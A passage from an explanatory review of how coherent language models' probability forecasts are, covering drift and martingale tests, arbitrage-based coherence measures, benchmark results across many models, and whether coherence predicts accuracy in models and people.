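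| Forecaster's fault | Detected by average drift | Detected by movement |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 60 percent instead of 50 | 52% | 6% |
| Gives earlier beliefs too much weight | 10% | 100% |
| Gives earlier beliefs too little weight | 3% | 70% |
| Overreacts to new evidence | 3% | 62% |
| Underreacts to new evidence | 8% | 63% |
| None (false alarms) | 5% | 5% |

The movement test almost never detects the wrong prior because it gives little weight to drift that starts near 50 percent, and none to drift that starts at exactly 50. The drift test misses most of the other faults because upward and downward errors cancel. Even the wrong prior was detected by the drift test only 11 percent of the time with ten forecasts. The simulations also ran until a correct forecaster would be almost certain of the answer, so a real test with partial evidence would usually be weaker.

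### Tests of updating in language models

Some tests check whether a language model's answers change when it receives no new outside evidence. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes had models continue random sequences, such as a series of yes-or-no outcomes. In the yes-or-no experiments, the models mostly satisfied the martingale property over short continuations but clearly violated it over longer ones.

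Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied this test to ordinary multiple-choice questions by asking a model the same question many times in a row with its earlier answers in view. Those answers contain no new facts, so the model's average probabilities shouldn't change. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers reduced the drift by starting the list with answers the model had given separately, and also by training the model to match its own later probabilities.

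Less drift didn't always mean better calibration. On one set of common-sense questions, starting with five earlier answers raised accuracy from 50 to 78 percent, but it also raised calibration error (the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of its answers that were correct) from 0.13 to 0.20. On another set, calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.13. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model can be stable without being well calibrated.

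Reasoning can also move a model's forecast predictably. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used another model, GPT-4o, to rate the belief expressed at each step of a model's written reasoning, then tested whether the belief at one step predicted the next change. A score of 0.04 means that when the belief is 10 points higher, the next change tends to be 0.4 points more upward. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of six models, three prompts and three areas (forecasting, debates about values, and decisions on academic papers). It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for debates about values.

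He and colleagues interpret positive scores as entrenchment, meaning that reasoning strengthens a model's initial belief. In forecasting, entrenchment seems to depend on the method. When two copies of a model debated each other instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was statistically significant. A positive score could also mean that a model's initial beliefs are too cautious and that reasoning corrects them. However, on forecasting questions with known answers, larger scores were associated with worse Brier scores, which is some evidence for entrenchment.

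Other tests give a model evidence and compare its new probabilities with the correct ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model receives the prior and the exact reliability of each experiment, so the researchers can calculate what it should believe after every result. All five models updated badly when they answered without written reasoning. After several experiments, the probability they gave the true class was at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal forecaster that chose its own experiments.

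With reasoning switched on, the three models that support it came close to the exact answers. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but made up the results. With code execution, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal forecaster. Andrews also cites Qiu and colleagues, who greatly improved models' use of Bayes' rule by training them on the predictions of a Bayesian model.

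These results suggest that current models can update well when someone gives them the prior and the reliability of the evidence. In real forecasting, a model has to supply both, and correct arithmetic won't fix a bad prior. Testing for that would mean asking a model about many open questions, giving it real news as it arrives, and measuring the average drift. He and colleagues leave tests with outside evidence to future work, noting the difficulty of making sure that the model's search for evidence doesn't simply find the answer.

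## How coherent are the probabilities that language models give?

In early tests, language models broke simple rules of probability. The incoherent GPT-4 forecasts described earlier come from a 2023 study by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) reported errors that resemble those people make. The same year, OpenAI's o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, failed more than half of the negation checks run by Paleka and colleagues. These models are now old, and tests from 2026 show that some newer ones come close to coherence, but the result depends heavily on the model and on how the evaluator asks.

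### Fifteen models and 14 linked questions

Andrews and Sarkar took 100 cases, each a single stock on a single day between August and December 2025. They showed the model the stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days, without naming the company, and asked for the probability of one event on the next trading day. The 14 events were the combinations of four ranges described earlier. They asked each question in a new session, so the model could not see its other answers. This imitates ordinary use, where different people ask related questions separately.

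The most closely studied model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The average arbitrage profit available against its forecasts was 0.0021, so making a set of forecasts coherent would, on average, have required moving each one by at most about 0.2 percentage points. That is small, but it is about forty times the most that rounding could produce.

The other 14 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were all less coherent. The worst was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.199. That is only slightly more coherent than a forecaster who answers 50 percent to all 14 questions, which allows a profit of 0.25. That forecaster's probabilities for the four ranges add up to 200 percent, so a bettor can sell a ticket on each range that pays 25 cents if the range is correct, collect 50 cents in total and pay out 25.

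The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The researchers could reliably tell apart 101 of the 105 pairs of models by their profits, but only 32 by their Brier scores. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean the same order). These results cover only stock returns and one style of prompt, and the ranking might change with another.

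Incoherence increased when questions linked two stocks or two days. The researchers showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once and added 16 questions about both, such as whether both would land in their lowest ranges. The average profit rose by 0.0024. Adding a question can never lower the profit, so some increase was likely. The researchers therefore also compared sets of eight questions each. Every set had four questions about the ranges for stock A and four about combinations of A and B.

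- In a linked set, the four combinations together made up one range. For example, A is in its lowest range and B is in its first, second, third or fourth. These four forecasts must add up to the forecast for A's lowest range.
- In a dispersed set, each combination belonged to a different range of A, so each one only had to be no more likely than its range.

The average profit was 0.0010 higher for linked sets with two stocks and 0.0021 higher with two days, so the number of questions is not the whole explanation. Each extra equation is another constraint that separate answers can violate.

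Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can score yet. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, between three and four times the next-day profit. They did not grow between two and ten years, so distance alone probably doesn't explain the increase. The long-range prompts were also more complicated, because they included an instruction to assume that the stock would survive. A model can answer such questions by reusing the stock's past returns, so profits may not be this low for long-range forecasts about politics or technology.

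### The same questions in different prompts

An irrelevant remark in the prompt could make GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts about ten times as incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar kept the same 14 events and added a note from an imaginary user. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a note saying that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 percent. Notes about having had coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70 percent also raised the arbitrage profit.

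The first note could be a reason to change the forecasts, since an optimistic user might know something about the stock. But a model that raises the chance of a gain should lower the chance of no gain by the same amount. One possible explanation is that the model moves every answer towards 70 percent, including the answers for opposite events, which then add up to more than 100 percent.

Relevant information had mixed effects. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but telling the model to do the counting itself made them less coherent. Naming the company increased the profit a little, and adding a news headline increased it more.

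Asking all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the profit to about what rounding alone would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers worse. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore give coherent forecasts when it sees how the questions are related. Asking everything at once mostly tests whether a model can make its probabilities consistent, while separate prompts test whether its answers agree when nothing in the prompt indicates the connection.

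### Negations and sets of three outcomes

Some software acts directly on a model's probabilities, for instance by flagging a claim when its probability passes a threshold. TypeSafe's Jev, a "typed-decision" model for such software, returns a probability instead of text. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev on 160 items, each with exactly three possible labels. In 100 of them, the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied, whether it did *not* apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which label applied.

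They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and obtained its probabilities in two ways. One was to read the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next word of its answer. The other was to ask the model to write down a probability.

| | Jev | Qwen, next word | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between 1 and the total for "X" and "not X" | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
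| Average total for "X" and "not X" | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19% | 67% | 12% |
| Above 50% for both, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Below 50% for both, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

The arbitrage profit on a pair is half its gap, so Jev's average profit was 0.032. Jev came closest to coherence, but its gap was still about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. The probabilities Jev gave to the three labels added up to more than 100 percent on 159 of the 160 items.

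The earlier counting argument proves that Jev is miscalibrated, without using the correct labels. Exactly one label in three applies, so a calibrated forecaster's probabilities must average 33.3 percent, but Jev's averaged 38.0 percent.

When asked which of the three labels applies, Jev gave probabilities that always added up to 100 percent. However, they differed from its separate yes-or-no answers by 9 points on average, and rescaling those answers to total 100 percent didn't reduce the gap. Sending all ten questions about an item in one request didn't help Jev either. It did help GPT-OSS-120B, possibly because that model can write out reasoning that compares the questions.

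This comparison covers one version of Jev and one language model with its written reasoning switched off. Other models may do better. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement summed to almost exactly 1.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models separately for the chances of success and failure in 60 everyday scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. For 14 of the models, the two chances added up to more than 100 percent, by an average of 4 to 17 points depending on the model. For the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, they added up to less than 100 percent, by 5 and 8 points. When a scenario stated the probability, all the models repeated it and the errors disappeared.

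Cho and Koshiyama call it optimism when a model's probabilities for good and bad outcomes add up to more than 100 percent. But as with the two parties in an election, the total doesn't show which probability is too high. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave good outcomes an average of 57 percent and bad ones 56 percent. The results are better evidence that many models overrate whichever outcome the question mentions, as Jev does with single labels.

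### Conjunctions, graded evidence and two-step questions

Current models rarely rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. In English, the five models that Cho and Koshiyama tested on this made the error 0 to 10 percent of the time. They did much worse when the evidence in a scenario became steadily stronger, with the probability moving in the wrong direction in 28 to 33 percent of comparisons.

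These reversals suggest poor judgment, but they don't by themselves allow a Dutch book, because each answer is conditional on different evidence and the laws of probability don't determine which evidence is favourable.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, reported frequent coherence errors on questions that take two steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Their set of tests is also called CoherenceBench. They asked a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters each question 16 times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. On 31 percent of the questions, the model was more confident about the whole question than about the second step when it was given the answer to the first. They treat this as incoherent because the second step alone should be easier.

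That figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent probability to a famous person having directed the film, and it can give that person's birthplace. If the real director is obscure, supplying the name makes the birthplace harder to give, and the model's confidence should fall. Its probabilities could still be coherent, even though it was wrong about the film. With only 16 answers per question, random variation will also often put the first question's measured confidence above the second's when the model's true confidence is the same on both.

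The same limit affects the rewording test. The model's confidence differed by 16 points on average between two versions of a question, but two samples of 16 answers would differ by about 14 points by chance if the true share were 50 percent both times.

### Why the answers don't fit together

Psychologists have explained similar errors in people by assuming that we estimate probabilities from small, imperfect samples of memories. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, imagine someone who counts how many remembered cases include the event, but misreads each case with a small probability d. If the true share is p, the average estimate is:

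p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

This pulls every estimate towards 50 percent. For an event and its negation the errors cancel, so the average total is still 1. For three outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the average total is 1 + d. Zhu and Griffiths proposed a related sampling account of language models.

Jev partly fits this pattern. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14, which would require d = 0.14. The formula then predicts an average of 62 percent for "one of the other two labels applies", which is what Jev gave. But "the label is not X" describes the same event, and Jev gave that 67 percent. Qwen's next-word probabilities for the three labels added up to less than 1, which the account can't explain.

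Random variation between answers explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked the model each question five times, and it gave the same answer every time for 95 percent of the questions. Averaging the five answers therefore reduced its incoherence only a little.

Another possible cause is that models too readily accept claims they know little about. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) calls this suggestibility and finds more of it on claims where models are less accurate. If a model sees rival answers one at a time and finds each plausible, the probabilities it gives them will add up to more than 100 percent. Jev's results are consistent with this, since its average gap between "X" and "not X" was 0.142 when it was least certain about X and 0.018 when it was most certain.

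The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant also changes the errors in its probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after this training. The combined probability that models gave to success and failure rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models. The researchers suggest that developers' different training goals explain the difference, but they haven't tested this.

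### Two authors who disagree

A model can also become incoherent by predicting text perfectly. Dragonevskiy proves this with an example of two authors who have written the same amount. The first always asserts a claim and writes formally 80 percent of the time, while the second always denies it and writes formally 20 percent of the time.

1. If each author wrote 1,000 texts, 1,000 of the 2,000 are formal. The first author wrote 800 of these and the second wrote 200.
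2. After a formal prompt, the best prediction is therefore that the text will assert the claim with a probability of 80 percent. After a casual prompt, it is 20 percent.
3. Within each style, these probabilities are coherent. After a formal prompt, for instance, the claim gets 80 percent and its denial gets 20 percent.
4. A bettor can sell the model a $1 ticket on the claim for 80 cents in a formal conversation and buy one for 20 cents in a casual conversation. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. The total stake is $2, which makes the arbitrage profit 0.3.

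More data or a larger model wouldn't remove the difference between the two probabilities, because both are already the best possible predictions. The difference depends only on how strongly style is linked to the author, and it would be zero if both authors used a formal style equally often.

Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that the model has made no mistake, since style is evidence about who is writing, but replies that a user's choice of style is no evidence about the claim. The 80 percent is a correct prediction of what a formal text would assert, but the user wanted to know whether the claim is true. The theorem covers models that only predict text, and developers train assistants further. It therefore shows one way that incoherence can arise, but not how much of the incoherence in current assistants comes from it.

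Dragonevskiy also measured how much small models' answers depend on the question's format. The models answered questions such as whether one mountain is higher than another, both in yes-or-no form in Russian and in true-or-false form in English. The table shows the profit from betting on one format against the other, which is half the difference between the two probabilities.

| Model | Average profit across formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 |
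|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.070 | 8% |

A profit above 0.25 means that the two answers were more than 50 percentage points apart. The largest model was less coherent across formats than the 3-billion-parameter model, and its problems were concentrated in certain subjects. On bets using negations and paraphrases, its median profit was zero for capital cities, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers, close to the maximum of 0.5. This pattern fits the two-author theorem, but Dragonevskiy found it only after the planned analysis and does not treat it as a test of the theorem.

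The probabilities inside a model may be more coherent than its answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) examined 12 models with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to estimate whether a statement is true, false or neither. It compared the probe's probabilities for single statements with those for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P." The median adjustment needed to make these coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. It is hard to tell how much of this coherence comes from the models, because the labels used to train the probe on conditional statements follow much the same three-valued logic as the test.

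### What averages hide

A low average can hide a few large errors, which matter to anyone who acts on single answers. GPT-OSS-120B allowed an average profit of 0.0021, but the profit was less than 0.001 on 52 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six of them. Gaps of more than 10 points from coherence were less common in Qwen3.8-27B's written probabilities than in Jev's, yet Qwen3.8-27B's average gap was almost twice as large. When its probabilities were incoherent, the gap was often very large, partly because 70 percent of its written probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05.

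Combining different checks can also hide the ones a model fails. Before running the format experiment, Dragonevskiy decided to treat incoherence within a single format as negligible if every model's median profit was below 0.05. All four models met this standard, and the 7-billion-parameter model's median was 0.0001. But a model can pass most of the combined checks, such as paraphrases and conjunctions, by being certain of everything. On negations alone, the 7-billion-parameter model's median profit was 0.04 in Russian and 0.11 in English.

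Dragonevskiy then measured the models' confidence on a scale from 0 for a forecast of 50 percent to 1 for complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter model, whose incoherence was near zero, scored close to 1 almost everywhere. On its lowest-scoring check, 90 percent of its answers were above 0.70, which corresponds to a forecast of about 95 or 5 percent. On its highest-scoring check, 90 percent were above 0.94. Dragonevskiy concludes that the larger Qwen models look more coherent at least partly because they are more overconfident. SmolLM3 didn't show this pattern. It was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as a sensible forecaster would be.

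The Qwen model in CoherenceBench also looked coherent because its stated confidence was so high. When Matta and colleagues prompted the model to state its confidence, instead of counting matching answers, its violations on two-step questions fell from 31 to 4.9 percent. But the stated confidence was almost 100 percent for nearly every answer, including the many wrong ones. Giving 100 percent to both steps and to the whole question satisfies the product rule, because 1 × 1 = 1. The problem showed up when the model's confidence in different answers to the same question was added together, because the total missed 100 percent by about 500 points on average.

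A model can also pass coherence checks by never committing itself, like the forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything. *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) therefore scores coherence and willingness to commit together.

### How misreading the answers looks like incoherence

Sometimes the evaluator's software misreads a model's answers, and the model then seems incoherent. Dragonevskiy reports three cases:

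- One answer option was a Cyrillic letter that matched the beginning of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the meaning of some answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the whole first run.
- One model's reasoning mode used up the first position in the reply, where the software expected to find the answer.
- When the options were numbered, the answers barely correlated with those in the other two formats, and an irrelevant introduction could reverse them.

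The software already excluded question sets in which the expected answer words had less than half of the total probability, but this filter caught none of the three faults. Bets between formats revealed them.

Software can also misread the probabilities that models write. Matta and colleagues warn that some models mix fractions and percentages. If a model writes "1" to mean 1 percent, software that expects a fraction will record a probability of 100 percent.

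Even without a software fault, two methods of getting probabilities from the same model can disagree. Qwen3.8-27B's next-word probabilities for "X" and "not X" summed to 26 points below 100% on average, while the probabilities it wrote out summed to 5 points above. An evaluator who used only one method would have been wrong about the direction of the model's errors. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even some confidence measures that score well on calibration give different results when the prompt is reworded.

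## Are more coherent forecasters more accurate?

Someone who needs forecasts for 2050 can't score them, but can measure how coherent they are. If coherent forecasters also tend to be accurate, measuring coherence would help in choosing a forecaster. Someone who has already chosen a model might instead use coherence to find which of its answers to distrust.

These two uses need different evidence. To choose between forecasters, we need to know whether the more coherent ones are more accurate on the same questions. To judge a single model's answers, we need to know whether it makes larger errors where it is less coherent. If a model were equally incoherent on every topic, that might be a reason to trust it less overall, but it wouldn't show which of its answers are worst.

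### Comparing language models with each other

Paleka and colleagues measured coherence and accuracy on two sets of questions: the 242 from Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 of the questions written from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. They built 15 forecasters from eight OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models, using six of the models both with and without written reasoning. For each of the ten checks, most forecasters answered 200 sets of linked questions from the platforms and 300 from the news.

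The researchers compared each forecaster's average violation with its average Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters were more accurate. They left out forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than always answering 50 percent, because including them would have unfairly strengthened the researchers' case. The table shows the correlations for both measures of violation, which are the profit in a logarithmic market and the frequentist metric.

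| Check | Platforms, profit | News, profit | Platforms, frequentist | News, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Longer product | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Or in two parts | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
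| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And with or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The product rule check predicted accuracy best. The negation check predicted it fairly well on the platform questions, but on the news questions the forecasters that did better on negation were slightly less accurate. The results also depend on the choice of measure. For total probability on the platform questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.20 with one measure and 0.77 with the other.

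One possible explanation is that a forecaster can pass some checks too easily without knowing anything. On the news questions, the three checks that catch a forecaster who always answers 50 percent (the product rule, the longer product and "or" in two parts) had correlations between 0.63 and 0.77. Of the other seven, only "and" came close, and the rest were between −0.36 and 0.30. The pattern is much less clear on the platform questions, so it may be a coincidence.

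### How strong is this evidence?

The correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, which aren't independent because many of them share a model. Two versions of GPT-4o, for instance, probably have similar strengths and weaknesses. Even if the forecasters were independent, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.8.

The study also produced 40 correlations for individual checks, and the highest of that many is usually partly due to luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole result for the product rule, because the rule's correlation was at least 0.69 with both measures on both sets of questions.

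A more serious problem is that general ability could make a model both more coherent and more accurate. A capable model makes fewer arithmetic mistakes and also knows more about politics. Paleka and colleagues therefore checked how well the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects that involves no forecasting, predicted their Brier scores. The error rates predicted them almost as well as the coherence measure, overall arbitrage profit, with correlations of 0.55 versus 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.38 versus 0.49 on the news questions.

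We can roughly estimate how much coherence might add. If the correlation between incoherence and MMLU error were 0.8, then among models with the same MMLU score, the correlation between arbitrage profit and the Brier score would be only about 0.35 on both sets of questions. The real correlation among such models could be higher or lower, and measuring it would require many models of similar ability.

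All of these models date from 2024, but more coherent models also tend to be more accurate in newer studies. As described earlier, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 among fifteen models on stock returns. In 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch compared nine AI agents and found a rank correlation of 0.85. The most coherent agent, built on Claude Opus 5, was also the most accurate, and the least coherent, built on Claude Sonnet 5, was the least accurate. General ability could explain this too, since Opus is the more capable of the two models.

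The reason coherence and accuracy are correlated may not matter to someone who only wants to pick the best of several ordinary models. It matters more for an unusual model because, if general ability explains the correlation, a model that is coherent for some other reason may not be accurate.

### Comparing one model's answers

Potash tested whether a model's least coherent answers are also its least accurate, using puzzles with exact answers. One puzzle is about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. In it, 30 percent of such claims are true, 65 percent of news sources are careful, and careful sources are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent. The puzzle also includes the track records of three sources and what each reports about the plant.

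The model can estimate the chance of closure in two ways. It can answer directly, or it can consider separately whether one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The correct probabilities are:

- 25.8 percent that the Gazette is careful, and 74.2 percent that it is careless
- 11.4 percent that the plant closes if the Gazette is careful
- 37.4 percent that the plant closes if the Gazette is careless

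By the law of total probability, the model's answers imply that the chance of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7 percent, a figure Potash calls the decomposition. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. The model's direct answer for the chance of closure should equal the decomposition.

Other puzzles are about which of three faults a machine has, or about claims that combine several facts. For the combined claims, Potash used real statements but replaced the names with invented ones so models couldn't answer from memory. Some puzzles state every probability, while others use only words such as "usually". Potash generated the verbal puzzles from hidden numbers, so their exact answers are still known. A model's error on them depends partly on how it turns "usually" into a number.

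Potash defines the residual as the gap between the direct answer and the decomposition, measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 percent, but much less near 0 or 100 percent.

A residual can come from a real conflict between a model's judgments or from answers that change with the wording. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the residuals for one puzzle were 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1, they would average zero and the model would merely be unstable. If they were all 0.3, rewording would not remove the conflict. In general:

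persistent residual² = average of (mean residual over the three wordings)² − noise² / 3

The last term is needed because the mean of three noisy residuals is rarely exactly zero, even when the model has no lasting conflict. "Noise" is the typical variation between wordings of the same question.

The table shows the results for seven models. The last column is the rank correlation, within each model, between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer.

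| Model | Average residual (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Persistent residual | Noise | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
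| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Gemini and GLM had the same average residual for different reasons. GLM's answers mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several of them would reduce the conflict, but more of Gemini's conflict was persistent and would remain after averaging. The persistent residual was clearly above zero for only four models (GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku), and the estimates are imprecise because they come from 57 puzzles. DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its average residual because squaring gives more weight to a few large conflicts.

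When the puzzle was a simple calculation, as in the machine and news-source puzzles with every number stated, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055. The largest residuals were on combined claims described only in words, where Haiku averaged 0.80 and Gemini 0.64. More reasoning didn't seem to help. GPT and Opus wrote the least, at 400 to 500 tokens (word fragments) per answer, while DeepSeek wrote about 16,900. When a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

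Potash also tested whether models could work out the effect of an action. In one puzzle, workers had mostly used slow charging on batteries from a better production line, so slow-charged batteries would have lasted well anyway. The models almost always adjusted for this. DeepSeek and GLM each made one clear mistake, giving the success rate among batteries that had received one type of charging instead of the rate if all batteries received it. The coherence check caught both mistakes because each model's other answers contained everything needed to calculate the correct rate.

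Every model was less accurate where it was less coherent. The direct answer's average error was between 2.2 and 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate overall, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 across the seven. But Gemini and GLM were equally coherent, and their average errors were 0.73 and 0.41.

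### How much of this is just arithmetic?

Some relation between residuals and errors is inevitable. If the direct answer and the decomposition are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth. In log-odds:

size of residual ≤ error of direct answer + error of decomposition

If the residual is 0.5, at least one of the two forecasts must therefore be wrong by 0.25 or more. This is another version of the earlier lower limit on a forecaster's largest mistake, and it holds for any model on any question.

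The inequality doesn't show that the error is in the direct answer. Nor does it make a small residual a sign of accuracy, because both answers can be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was 0.34, about four times its average residual, so its two answers must usually have shared most of their error, and comparing them could not detect the shared part.

Suppose the two answers had independent, normally distributed errors of equal size. The arithmetic alone would then create a rank correlation of nearly 0.4 between the residual and the direct answer's error, about the same as Haiku's. The more error the two answers share, the smaller this correlation becomes, so the arithmetic can't explain GPT's 0.62.

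Puzzle difficulty probably explains much of the rest. Averaged over all the models, the direct answer's error was 0.09 on puzzles that stated every number and 0.69 on those that used words. Residuals were also generally larger on the verbal puzzles. Combining both kinds therefore produces a correlation even if the residual doesn't predict which verbal puzzles a model got wrong. An evaluator could have guessed by looking at the puzzles that the verbal ones would be harder. A stricter test would measure the correlation among puzzles of equal difficulty.

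### Which answer should we trust?

A large residual shows that at least one of a model's forecasts is wrong, but doesn't show which. In the example of the textile plant, suppose a model correctly gives a 31 percent chance of closure, but overestimates the chance that the Gazette is careful at 60 percent. The decomposition then gives 0.6 × 0.114 + 0.4 × 0.374 = 22 percent. Another model might give the correct probability for the Gazette, but a direct answer of 22 percent for closure. Both models have a gap of 9 points, but the first is wrong about the Gazette and the second is wrong about the closure.

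Both kinds of error occurred in Potash's tests. The table covers only answers with a residual above 0.5. It leaves out GPT and Opus, which had only two and four such answers.

| Model | Incoherent answers, out of 130 | Error of direct answer | Error of decomposition | Decomposition closer to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
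| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

Breaking a question into parts helps if the model judges the parts well but combines them badly, and hurts if the model misjudges a part. DeepSeek's errors, for example, were mainly in its probabilities for the hidden cause. The answer calculated from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer on 39 to 49 percent of the puzzles, depending on the model. We need questions with known answers to learn which of the two to prefer for a given model.

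### Are coherent people more accurate?

Early studies of people found little connection between coherence and calibration. *Coherence, Calibration, and Expertise in Judgmental Probability Forecasting* (Wright, Rowe and colleagues, 1994) found no relation between the two, and a 1988 study by Wright and others found no significant correlation. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009), which reviews this work, compares a coherent forecaster to a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long and so gives consistent but wrong measurements.

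Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that these studies could easily have missed a real connection between coherence and accuracy, because they had too few participants and measured the two differently. The accuracy measure counted every error, but in the coherence measure a total that was too high could cancel out one that was too low, so someone whose totals were 130 and 70 percent could look coherent on average.

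Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, averaged a group's forecasts but gave more weight to people whose answers were more coherent. This improved accuracy by up to 30 percent compared with a simple average.

Collins and colleagues reanalysed data from this work, in which 58 psychology students answered questions on 60 topics. For one topic, the students gave probabilities that the first person on the Moon was Neil Armstrong, that it wasn't Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one of the two. The probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the probability that it was one of them. Collins and colleagues first replaced each student's answers with the closest coherent ones. This correction is guaranteed to improve accuracy, so making it first meant that any further gain came from the weights alone.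 In the best case, weighting reduced the average error by another 21.4 percent.

The gain was larger when the related questions were far apart. One group of students answered all four Moon questions in a row, while another answered a question on each of the other topics before returning to the Moon. Someone who is guessing can easily keep four answers in a row coherent but will probably forget a guess made 60 questions ago, whereas someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give coherent answers either way. Coherence is therefore better evidence of knowledge when it is hard to achieve without knowledge, which is a reason to ask language models related questions in separate conversations.

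A student's coherence on one topic was much less informative about their accuracy on the others. When Collins and colleagues based the weights only on coherence on other topics, the gains were inconsistent for the group with spaced questions and almost disappeared for the other group. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), Fan and colleagues similarly found that weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

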